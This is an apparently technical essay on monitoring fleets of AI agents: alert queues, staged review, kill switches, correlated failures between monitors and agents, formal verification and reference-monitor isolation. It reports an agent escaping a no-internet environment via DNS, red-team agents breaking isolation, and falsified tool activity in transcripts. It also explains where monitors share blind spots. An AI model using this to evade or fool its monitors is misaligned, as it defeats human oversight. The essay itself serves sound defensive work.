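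A blocking monitor would slow the agents down instead of building up such a queue, because an agent makes no new requests while it waits for approval. If an agent needs half a second to produce an action and then waits half a second for approval, it completes one action a second, half its pace without the monitor.

False alarms create a second queue, of alerts waiting for human review. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the 2,000 actions each second, it sends reviewers two false alarms a second, or 172,800 a day. At three minutes per alarm, that would keep 360 reviewers busy around the clock. Ten reviewers could keep up only if the false-alarm rate fell to about one in 36,000 actions. If one action in a million is a real violation, then at the 0.1% rate reviewers would see about one real violation for every 1,000 false alarms, and they would probably start to dismiss alarms without looking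 closely.

A common way to reduce both queues is to use a fast check to select cases for a slower one. In the example, a first check that takes a hundredth of a second might flag 1% of actions, or 20 a second. If a stronger model takes five seconds to examine each of these, the two stages together run about 120 judgments at once instead of 1,000. If the stronger model dismisses 99% of the false alarms it receives, a false alarm reaches reviewers about every five seconds, which still requires 36 people. The extra stage also adds misses, so if each stage detects 95% of the violations it receives, together they detect only about 90%.

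In rough outline, OpenAI's monitoring system starts with small classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity and are set to tolerate false alarms. A reviewer model then reads the agent's reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can reconstruct the whole case. For sensitive work, another automated stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. The most advanced training runs skip the classifiers and start with the reviewer model. In its August post, OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

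To find violations that the classifiers miss, OpenAI also sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the activity they clear. If the classifiers miss a single violation, the sample has a one in 20 chance of including it, but if they miss 60 similar ones, the chance of including at least one is about 95%. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover the kinds of violation that the classifiers repeatedly miss, but a poor way to stop any particular attack.

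### Fast local checks and slower central review

Local and central monitors can divide the work according to the time available. On a drone, an onboard monitor can enforce a flight boundary within 0.2 seconds, while a ground station checks whether the fleet's flight plans conflict over the next few minutes. For AI agents, a local rule for each agent can block a forbidden action in milliseconds, while a central reviewer can look for patterns across agents. If distributed monitors check a property of the whole system without a central monitor, the messages between them add delay.

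The local rules also have to limit the damage agents can do before the central review is finished. Suppose each of ten customer-service agents can refund $100 every ten seconds, and a central monitor needs one minute to add up the refunds and stop the agents. They could pay out $6,000 in that minute without breaking the limit per order. In general, the possible loss is

loss per second × delay of the central review in seconds

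If the company can tolerate a loss of $500, the local monitors must limit the fleet to $500 in refunds a minute, or one $100 refund per agent every two minutes. If the central review were twice as fast, agents could issue refunds twice as often. The central monitor's speed therefore affects the business as well as safety, because a slower review requires tighter limits on legitimate work.

This arrangement does not help when a single action completes the harm and only a central monitor can recognise it. In that case, the agent has to wait for the central monitor to approve the action before taking it.

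### From one blocked action to a halted fleet

The mildest response is to reject one action and let the agent propose another, as Agent-C does. A monitor can also take away some of an agent's tools, pause the agent, end the whole job or stop every job of the same kind. A broader response prevents more harm if the alarm is real and wastes more work if it is false. If a response costs C whether or not the alarm is real, and prevents a harm of H if it is real, it is worthwhile when the probability of a real violation exceeds

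C / H

If a violation could cause $100,000 in harm, pausing one job at a cost of $1,000 makes sense when the probability of that harm is above 1%, while a halt that costs $50,000 requires a probability above 50%. Designers can therefore automate the cheap responses, giving people time to consider the expensive ones. Under OpenAI's August rule, which follows the same logic, staff should pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

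In September 2026, an agent in a training run exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to reach an outside chatbot from an environment meant to have no internet access. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, staff were unsure whether to stop it, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. Detection accounted for less than a tenth of the total delay, so a faster monitor would have made little difference.

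OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system for stopping research jobs that the company introduced in November. Every job receives an identification number. Before a model produces output for a job, the software running the model checks with a central service that the job is still authorised. Once a person or monitoring system orders a stop, the service rejects all further requests from that job. OpenAI put this check in the software that runs the models because researchers keep changing the code of their own experiments. The service fails closed, so a breakdown would stop model output across the company's research.

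At OpenAI, a stop takes effect within 35 seconds. An agent taking two actions a second could complete 70 in that time. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, attributes the delay to a cache, which stores recent answers so that the central service does not have to process every request afresh. OpenAI has thus accepted a slower response in exchange for a lighter load, but it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

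CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when the stop order arrives. Control Room therefore would not have shortened the staff's hesitation in September. Cutting off the model may also leave the job's ordinary code running, such as a program the agent has already started to copy files. OpenAI has not published independent tests of the 35-second figure or the number of stops caused by false alarms.

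After the September incident, OpenAI halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all their use of tools, from 20 September, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report in The Verge. The halt went much further than ending one run, and was separate from the two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by reward) that OpenAI had announced in August.

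A halt on this scale came too late to prevent the violation that prompted it, but its purpose was to prevent others. Stopping one agent may be enough if it escaped through a mistake of its own, but a configuration error shared by many environments gives every other agent in them the same opportunity to escape.

The September pause has ended. OpenAI resumed training and internal use of these models on 1 October, after 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports, and announced this on 23 October. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident itself to 2 September, which does not fit the other accounts and may be a misprint for 20 September.)

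During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in the company's own services, which let them escape isolation, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these before it resumed, and states that it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. Training now takes place without live internet access. An agent that escapes its immediate environment should therefore face further barriers before it can harm anyone outside, which gives monitors and staff more time to stop it.

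## Independence: when a monitor fails together with what it watches

Even a fast monitor with full coverage gives no protection if it fails on the same occasions as the system it watches. Suppose an AI agent breaks a rule in one task out of 1,000, and its monitor would miss a violation in one task out of 1,000. If these failures were independent, there would be one undetected violation in a million tasks. The true rate may be far higher, because a task that causes the agent to fail may also cause the monitor to fail.

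### Why the two probabilities cannot be multiplied

Suppose 1% of tasks are hard. On a hard task, the agent has a 0.1 probability of breaking the rule, and the monitor would miss the violation with the same probability. On all other tasks, neither fails. Each then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of tasks, or one in 1,000, as before. But both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of tasks, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate found by multiplying their separate failure rates. This can happen even if the agent and the monitor share no parts, as long as the same tasks are hard for both.

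In general, let b(x) be the probability that the system fails in situation x, and t(x) the probability that the monitor would miss that failure. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the probability of an undetected failure as

E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is the average over all situations and the covariance, Cov, is positive if b and t tend to be high in the same situations. In the example, the covariance is 0.000099, which is nearly all of the 0.0001. It would be negative if each party did best where the other did worst. Littlewood and Miller showed that forcing developers to use different methods can in principle achieve this.

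### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The classic evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority result. The method relies on the assumption that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this with 27 programs written from one specification. Each program ran one million automated tests, according to Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*.

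Each program was very reliable on its own, but *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that more than one program failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. The original experiment rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for the particular problem the programmers had to solve. Ghanem attributes the joint failures to people with similar training making similar mistakes in the same hard places. He also reports that two 2026 preprints repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and again found many joint failures.

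Littlewood and Rushby warn against concluding that different versions are useless. Knight and Leveson's own experiments show that the gains can be considerable on average, and the Airbus flight control systems have apparently had no critical failure where they use different versions. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (2017) that the Airbus record may instead reflect how rarely such carefully built software fails. Either way, an engineer cannot tell from an average gain how much protection a particular monitor adds to a particular system.

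### Littlewood and Rushby's bound

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is valid. Their idea grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The station has a software protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired one, and either can shut down the reactor. The hard-wired system was simple enough that someone might claim it had no faults, which nobody could plausibly claim about the software.

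They apply the same reasoning to a complex system with a simple monitor. Call the monitor perfect if it will never miss a critical failure, however long it operates. For any short period,

P(system fails and monitor misses it) ≤ P(system fails and monitor is imperfect)

because a perfect monitor misses nothing, so every miss must come from an imperfect one. The right-hand side equals

P(system fails) × P(monitor is imperfect)

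provided that these two probabilities are known. This multiplication is valid because perfection does not vary from one situation to the next. Learning that the monitor would miss a failure right now suggests that the current situation is hard, and therefore that the system is more likely to fail. Learning that the monitor has a flaw somewhere reveals nothing about the current situation.

Let F be the system's failure rate and P the probability that the monitor is imperfect. One way to understand P is to imagine many teams building the monitor by the same methods, with P as the share whose monitor has a flaw. Dividing by the length of the period turns the probabilities into rates and gives a bound of F × P. Littlewood and Rushby then add M, the rate of undetected failures from mechanisms that the system and the monitor share, such as a sensor:

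rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F × P

F and P exclude anything already counted in M. The bound is conservative because it treats an imperfect monitor as if it missed every failure.

Nobody knows F and P exactly, and this uncertainty can reintroduce dependence. If the system fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and therefore trust the monitor less as well. Littlewood and Rushby consider this unlikely to matter when the monitor is a simple check taken directly from the safety case. Littlewood and Povyakalo developed a more cautious approach for pairs of protection systems, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that one probability is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that the other is too, they can be 85% confident that the product is below 10⁻⁸.

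### How the shared part dominates

Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 hours, so F = 10⁻⁴ per hour, and its monitor has a flaw with probability P = 10⁻³. The table shows the effect of changing M and P.

| M per hour | P | Bound on undetected failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

If the monitor shares nothing with the system it watches, it reduces the rate of undetected failures by a factor of at least 1,000. With M = 10⁻⁶, shared mechanisms cause only about 1% of all failures, but the upper bound on the rate of undetected failures is 11 times higher than with nothing shared. Making the monitor perfect would lower this bound by 9%, whereas reducing M to 10⁻⁷ would lower it by 82%. It therefore makes sense to give the monitor its own sensor before spending more on proving its software correct.

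Very small values are hard to justify for either number. Guidance for British civil nuclear systems recommends claiming no less than 10⁻⁵ for the probability of faults common to all parts of a system. Littlewood and Rushby expect good design to make M small for a monitored system. They cite 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ as a credible range for P, but admit that nobody had experience of assessing it. Evidence for a low P includes a simple design, a formal proof that the software meets its specification, and tests without failures. A single failure in the final tests shows that the monitor is imperfect, and the developers must then replace it.

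Aviation guidance already suggests that a system can reach Level A, the highest level of assurance, by combining a Level A monitor with a Level C component that performs the system's function. Most of the scrutiny then goes to the monitor, the simpler component.

### The bound for false alarms

Littlewood and Rushby give a similar bound for false alarms:

rate of false alarms ≤ M₂ + F₂ × P₂

M₂ is the rate of false alarms from shared mechanisms. P₂ is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that can cause false alarms, and F₂ is the rate at which a monitor with such a flaw raises them. If F₂ is 10⁻³ per hour, P₂ is 10⁻³ and M₂ is zero, the monitor raises on average at most one false alarm per million hours.

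F does not appear in this formula, because a monitor can raise a false alarm while the system is working normally. Making the system more reliable therefore reduces undetected failures but not false alarms. If no test results show that F₂ is low, Littlewood and Rushby would want P₂ to be around 10⁻⁶, unless false alarms did little harm. Neither bound covers a monitor that correctly checks an unsuitable property, as happened on Flight 903.

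### The Airbus A340 fuel emergency

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 was 11 hours into a flight from Hong Kong to London when engines 1 and 4 stopped in quick succession. The crew diverted to Amsterdam and landed on three engines (SKYbrary, *A346, en-route, near Amsterdam Netherlands, 2005*). The remaining fuel was in other tanks, and a separate source of low-fuel warnings did not help.

Two computers managed the fuel. They compared their health, and the healthier one took control. Both had known faults but met the minimum standard for flight. The one in control could no longer send commands to the pumps, but the other may have rated its own health even lower, which would have prevented a handover.

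A different device, the fuel data concentrator, measured the fuel levels independently and generated a warning when they fell too low. That warning had to pass through the flight warning computer and never reached the pilots. AAIB's *AAR 4/2007 Airbus A340-642, G-VATL, 9 February 2005* (2007; the date in the title is off by one day), the official British investigation report, explains that the flight warning computer disregarded the concentrator's data because its logic determined that at least one of the two fuel computers was still functioning.

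The separate warning thus depended on a judgement about the computers it was meant to check. A computer counted as "functioning" even if it could calculate the right commands but not deliver them. In terms of the bound, the logic that judged the fuel computers' health belonged to M, even though the concentrator was a separate device with its own measurements.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest a plausible reason for the design. A working fuel computer had more sensor data than the concentrator and could judge the fuel levels more accurately, so ignoring the concentrator would prevent false alarms. If that was the reason, the designers reduced false alarms by adding a shared mechanism that made missed alarms more likely. Littlewood and Rushby expect that a check on the fuel's distribution would raise fewer false alarms, so there would be less need to override it.

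Investigators recommended letting the concentrator trigger the warning regardless of the state of the fuel computers. Another recommendation, in the *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* from the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, was for the US authorities to review other large aircraft. Any low-fuel warning was to be independent of both the fuel control system and the fuel quantity display system.

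### When the monitor is a learned model

A language model that monitors an AI agent has no plausible claim to perfection. Nobody can prove that it will recognise every violation, and tests usually reveal some misses. P is then close to 1, and the bound becomes

M + F × 1 = M + F

which is the failure rate without any monitor. This is an inference from the formula, which Littlewood and Rushby designed for simple monitors.

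The monitor may still be useful even though the bound no longer supports any claim of benefit. In the ORBIT tests, a language model that judged single actions prevented most attacks by a compromised agent. Because the bound assumes that an imperfect monitor misses everything, it would show no benefit from that monitor. Developers of learned monitors therefore have to measure how often the monitor and the agent fail together.

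To measure how much a monitor fails together with the agent it watches, Ghanem proposes dividing the share of tasks with an undetected violation by the share that independence would predict. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, and its monitor misses 5% of violations that testers planted without using the agent. Independence predicts undetected violations in 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of tasks. If the developers find them in 0.4%, the ratio is 4, and the monitor is missing 20% of the agent's own violations. A test that used only planted violations would understate the monitor's miss rate by a factor of four.

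To count the missed violations, the developers need another way of finding them, such as careful human review. If reviewers find no missed violations in n independent tasks, the developers can be 95% confident only that the rate of missed violations is below about 3/n. To support a claim of one in a million, they would have to review about three million tasks. The result may also become outdated when the developers update either model.

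### Monitors that are nearly perfect

Zhao and colleagues offer a partial reply to the problem of imperfection. Long operation without failure cannot distinguish a perfect system from one that fails extremely rarely, so they replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability of at most some small number ε. A reactor protection system that has to act twice a year for 50 years faces about 100 demands. With ε = 10⁻⁴, it has a 99% chance of handling them all, so in practice it is as good as perfect.

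Let a be the probability that the main system fails on a demand, and p the probability that its backup is not quasi-perfect. A quasi-perfect backup fails with probability at most ε. If the backup is not quasi-perfect, Zhao and colleagues assume that it fails whenever the main system does. The probability that both fail is then at most

ε(1 − p) + a × p

For a = 10⁻³, ε = 10⁻⁴ and p = 0.1, this is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, about a fifth of the main system's own failure probability. So a backup can count towards the reliability of the whole system even if it isn't claimed to be perfect.

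However, the bound is lower than a only if ε is lower than a. The monitor in the previous example misses 5% of violations, and its agent commits a violation in 2% of tasks. Even if the developers were certain of the 5%, the bound would be 5%, which is higher than the 2% rate without a monitor. Zhao and colleagues also derived their result for protection systems that act on demand, and extending it to a monitor that watches continuously would need further work. The result is most useful for simple monitors with a long record of successful tests.

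### Shared errors among language models

Researchers have measured shared errors most thoroughly for language models that judge the answers of other models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. One of their datasets has 71 models and multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

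Kim and colleagues then had some models mark other models' answers. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider. They also underestimated stronger models, because they marked correct answers as wrong when they had answered the question incorrectly themselves. A monitor built on the same model as its agent could fail in a similar way, by approving an action that it would have taken itself.

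Using a panel of judges might seem to solve this, but its members share errors too. Suppose k judges each make errors with variance v, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is r. The variance of their average error is

(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1)r)

while n independent judges would have a variance of v / n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

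n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A panel of k judges is equivalent to k independent votes if the correlation r between them is 0, and to one vote if r is 1. As k grows, the equivalent number of independent votes, n, approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5 a panel of any size is equivalent to no more than two independent judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 human labels counted as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models gave 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. The panel was right in 72.0% of cases and its best member in 71.8%, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94% for the panel.

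The judges' agreement was also weaker evidence than it seemed. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more similar. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. Their main panel of ten judges (five small open-weight models with two prompts each) was worth about 3.5 independent votes. The table compares it with other panels. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models, and the last column gives 1/r.

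| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes | Limit for any number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.391 | 2.18 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: open-weight models | 10 | 0.206 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues: all frontier models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 2.3 |
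| Hossain and colleagues: frontier and open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 5.3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were right in 91% to 93% of cases, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Adding weaker models increased the number of effective votes, because their errors had little in common with those of the frontier models.

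More effective votes do not always mean better decisions. The majority of those three models was right in 93.3% of cases, compared with 91.5% for the majority of the mixed panel of 11. The measure can even rise when decisions get worse, because an average correlation can hide a small group of judges with the same weakness. Hossain and colleagues reversed the labels of some items on which a group of biased judges had strongly supported one response, so that these judges were now wrong together. The panel's effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but its majority decisions became less reliable.

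### How far judging resembles monitoring

Judges and language-model monitors both compare text with a standard, so they could plausibly make similar errors. One of Hossain and colleagues' datasets, a set of human preferences collected for safety training, is fairly close to a monitor's task. On it, the same three frontier models averaged only 71% accuracy and together were worth 1.37 votes.

But effective votes measure how far judges share errors with each other, while a monitor's value depends on the errors it shares with the agent. Kim and colleagues' marking experiment is therefore the closer comparison. Judges also choose between two or three answers to a short question, while a monitor may have to find one violation in hours of activity. Kohli cautions that the correlations could differ in tasks such as code review.

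Some of the measured errors may be reasonable disagreements about ambiguous questions. This cannot explain the whole effect, because Kohli's nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Agents and monitors could fail together more often in real use than in these tests, since an attacker can write text that deceives both an agent and a monitor from the same model family. But a monitor is instructed to look for violations, which might help it notice a mistake it would make as an agent. Only tests of actual pairs of agents and monitors can show which effect is stronger.

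### What copies of one monitor add

Distributed monitors are often copies of one program. Copies help against hardware faults, as in the steam boiler, where three monitors could still vote if the fourth stopped. They do not help against a flaw in the program, because every copy has it.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, use a model from reliability engineering that shows how much copies can achieve. Adapted to monitors, it works as follows. With probability g, a violation falls into a blind spot of the underlying language model, and every copy misses it. Otherwise, each copy misses it independently with probability q, since a language model's output is partly random. If k copies read the same trace and one alarm is enough, the probability that they all miss the violation is

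g + (1 − g) × qᵏ

If g = 0.05 and q = 0.1, one copy misses 14.5% of violations, two miss 6.0%, three miss 5.1%, and a hundred miss 5%. Two different monitors that each miss 14.5% would together miss 2.1% if their errors were independent. Some violations are hard for both to detect, so the real figure would be higher, but adding a different monitor could still work better than running a hundred copies of the first.

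In most fleets, each copy of the monitor reads a different agent's trace, so adding copies increases coverage without checking any agent twice. Whether the copies fail together matters most when the whole fleet makes the same mistake. Suppose a configuration error causes 1,000 agents to commit the same violation, and each agent has a monitor that misses such violations 5% of the time. If the monitors fail independently, about 950 raise an alarm. If they are identical and always agree, there is a 5% chance that none does. The average number of misses is 50 in both cases, but a single alarm may be enough to make staff inspect the whole fleet.

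Independence therefore depends more on how a monitor is built and what evidence it uses than on whether it is central or distributed. A central monitor that uses a different model and reads network records may be more independent of the agents than 1,000 local copies of the agents' own model. A shared log service and a processor that a local monitor shares with its agent would both still count towards M.

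Fleet designers can also combine different kinds of monitor, such as formal rules beside each agent and a language model at the centre. A fixed spending limit still works when a persuasive message misleads a language model. But Ghanem points out that formal checks restore independence only for the faults they cover, and a spending limit cannot detect a data leak.

### Independence between organisations

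People and organisations that check a system can also fail together with it. Ghanem reports that IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software, distinguishes three kinds of independence. Technical independence broadly means that the checkers did not build the system and that they form their own understanding of it. Managerial independence means that they choose what to examine and that they report outside the developer's chain of command. Financial independence means that the developer does not control their budget.

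Ghanem argues that these conditions no longer ensure different errors. Two organisations can be separate in all three ways and still use the same language model, or models trained on the same public data. They would satisfy the standard and have the same blind spots. He presents this as a hypothesis to test, since researchers have measured shared errors between some pairs of roles but not across all three roles of building, defending and testing a system.

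Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the independence of an audit separately on control of the auditor, shared technology and the reliability of the evidence, and the lowest of the three grades counts for the whole audit. For control, the lowest grade is self-review, followed by review by another team in the same reporting line and then by an outside organisation that the audited company pays. The top grade requires an auditor with enforceable rights of access whom someone other than the company appoints and pays. An outside auditor who relies on the company's own model to read its logs would still get a low overall grade because of the shared technology.

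The same questions apply to commitments that AI companies made in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to doing so. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. Embedded evaluators may get earlier and fuller access to evidence than evaluators working outside the company. But if the company pays them and can end their access, they lack financial independence and some managerial independence.

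Reviewers' independence also depends on how they work. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident relied on transcripts that OpenAI supplied, some of which contained falsified tool activity. Ghanem adds that a reviewer who reads a machine's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer independent of the machine. Embedded evaluators who review only the alerts from the company's own monitor can correct its false alarms, but they would also have to examine activity it had cleared to find the violations it missed.

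## Verifying and protecting the monitor itself

Engineers have to examine separately whether a monitor is correct, isolated and independent. A monitor is correct if it gives the verdict its specification requires for every trace it receives. It is isolated if the system it watches cannot alter, stop or bypass it. It is independent if it does not tend to fail when that system does. These qualities need separate examination because an independent monitor may still contain errors, and the system may still be able to switch it off.

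Three versions of the drone's height monitor show that each quality can occur without the other two:

- A correct monitor has code that provably implements the 120-metre limit. But it runs inside the flight software and reads the same altimeter, so a memory error can overwrite the limit and a stuck altimeter misleads both.
- An isolated monitor has its own sealed processor on the only line to the motors. But it also reads the drone's altimeter, and a programmer typed the limit as 210 metres.
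- An independent monitor comes from a different team and has its own altimeter and computer. But a rounding error makes it miss small breaches, and it obeys a shutdown command from the flight computer.

### Goodloe's challenges and Copilot

Goodloe lists eleven challenges for monitors that must guarantee safety. Three of them (safe steering, predicting violations in time and resisting attackers) were left for future work. The table shows how Copilot, NASA's monitoring framework, addresses the other eight. The last column is an inference about monitors that are language models.

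| Challenge | Copilot | Counterpart for a language-model monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Derive the specification from validated requirements | Case studies with aviation experts | Yes, people can derive a written policy the same way |
| State the property precisely | Stream equations with a defined meaning | None while the policy is in ordinary language |
| Obtain the necessary data | Samples program variables and sensors | Yes, from logs and transcripts |
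| Trace the code back to the requirements | Labels in the specification reappear in the code's documentation | None, as no identifiable part of the model implements a given rule |
| Survive faults that disable the system | Separate partitions, and voting between monitors | Yes, the model can run elsewhere |
| Avoid disturbing the system | Sampling and guaranteed schedules | Partial, as its response time varies |
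| Check the specification itself | Automated proofs | Partial, through review and test cases |
| Show that the monitor implements the specification | Tests and a proof for each monitor | Tests only |

Copilot's small specification language makes most of this possible. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) report in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* that Copilot rejects any specification that depends on future values or needs an unlimited history, so each stream can become a fixed-size array in the generated C program. Their example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures and turns the heating off when the average is above 21 °C. The array starts with five values of 19.5. A reading of 38.2 replaces the oldest and raises the average to 23.2, so the program calls the function that turns off the heating. The generated code has no loops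 or recursion, which keeps its running time and memory use predictable.

Copilot samples the system's variables to avoid the timing and certification problems of in-line checks. Pike, Goodloe and colleagues (2011), in *Monitor Synthesis for Software Health Management*, explain how sampling can miss errors. If a signal must repeat the pattern 0, 1, 1 but produces 0111011, which has one 1 too many, a monitor that skips a value may read 011011 and report nothing. A monitor that reads a value twice could raise a false alarm on a correct signal. A shared clock and a fixed schedule rule out these false alarms but not the missed errors.

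Copilot's prover can also check whether a specification makes sense. For example, the formula for keeping two aircraft apart should give the same answer from either aircraft's point of view. Goodloe's team proved this automatically by reversing the relative position and velocity. Laurent, Goodloe and Pike introduced the prover in *Assuring the Guardians* (2015) and used it to check voting algorithms.

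### Proving that the code matches the specification

At first, Copilot's developers generated random specifications and compared the C program's output with that of a simple interpreter. This found several bugs but could not cover every input. Scott and colleagues therefore built CopilotVerifier, which produces a proof for each monitor after Copilot generates its code.

For a stream s with k stored values, let buf be the array in the C program and j the current position in it. The specification and the program match at step n if

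s[n + i] = buf[(j + i) mod k] for i = 0, …, k − 1

CopilotVerifier first proves that they match at the start. It then assumes they match at an arbitrary step, advances both by one step, and proves that they still match and that both call the same alarm functions with the same values. By induction, they match at every step. The thermostat example takes five small proofs for the start and 44 for the step, 30 of which show that the program never reads or writes outside its array.

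The verifier found errors in Copilot itself. For example, the generated code gave the sign of zero as 1, but Copilot's definition gives 0. Scott and colleagues completed the project in just under a year. Engineers have used the verifier on monitors for drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. These monitors warn of dangerous mode changes before they happen, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal.

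The proof still relies on the C compiler, the verifier's models of both languages, and the alarm functions, which engineers write themselves. The verifier also examines a version of the program compiled with little optimisation, while the version that flies may be more heavily optimised. Another source of error is the code that connects a monitor to the flight software. *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification*, by Goodloe, Scott and Perez, describes Ogma, a tool that generates this code.

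A proof of this kind cannot reveal a missing requirement. After flight tests of airspeed monitors, Pike and colleagues noted that they had not thought to monitor for tape over a pitot tube, which measures airspeed.

Rule-based monitors for AI agents can follow Copilot's approach. *AgentSpec* and Progent both provide rule languages. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes Progent as checking every tool call against rules about tool names and arguments. *Agenra* (2026) adds a small core with machine-checked proofs, but the proofs don't cover the code that translates policies for the core and connects it to the tools. The data can also be wrong. If an attacker changes an entry in a trusted address directory, the monitor may follow its lookup rule correctly and still approve a message to the wrong person.

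A language model has no core of this kind to verify, so its developers have to rely on tests.

### Anderson's three criteria

The standard criteria for isolation come from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share computers. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that a malicious user might already have legitimate access. The study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of permissions. The mechanism that does this must meet three criteria:

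1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. The system always invokes it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson used a Honeywell computer to show how a system can fail these requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but suspended this check while the operating system worked on the program's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism would not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify, and attackers in security exercises had repeatedly broken into it.

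The table applies the criteria to three placements of a monitor.

| Criterion | On the agent's hardware | On separate hardware | Behind a gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected from tampering | Depends on the operating system | Strong, if the agent cannot send it updates or settings | Strong, if the agent has no administrative access |
| Always invoked | Only if every type of action passes through it | Only if it is on the line to the motors or tools | Yes, if the agent has no other route |
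| Small enough to verify | The shared operating system counts too | Easiest to achieve | Possible for rules, but not for a language model |

On an aircraft, a monitor can share a computer with the flight software if the operating system keeps them apart. Goodloe's group used systems that follow the ARINC 653 standard, which gives each program its own memory and time slots. The monitor therefore keeps running if the flight software crashes, and it cannot delay the flight software by running slowly. Because this protection depends on the operating system, engineers have to trust that too.

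Software agents can often achieve the same effect in several ways. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents and found that access checks were in individual tools, so a change that one tool blocked could still be made through another. *Kairos* (2026) avoids this by placing the monitor where data enters and leaves the agent's environment, with no other channel available. But a monitor there may not receive enough information to judge whether an action is legitimate. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which the point of enforcement determines both what a monitor can observe and what it can block.

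A language model with billions of parameters fails the third criterion. Designers can limit the consequences by using a small rule checker as the reference monitor and letting the language model only add refusals, so that a deceived model cannot allow an action the rules forbid.

Meeting the criteria does not make a whole system secure. Anderson's concept assumes that the system correctly identifies its users, that its equipment and communications are protected, and that its hardware works.

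### Credentials, logs and network paths

Anderson's criteria lead to design principles for AI agents. One is to keep credentials away from the agent. An agent with the password to a payment system could bypass the gateway, but if only the gateway has the password, the agent's direct requests will fail. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the monitor can add the credential itself once it has approved a request. Another principle is that the agent must not be able to change the monitor's rules. *Agenra* lets an agent propose actions but not edit policies or issue approvals.

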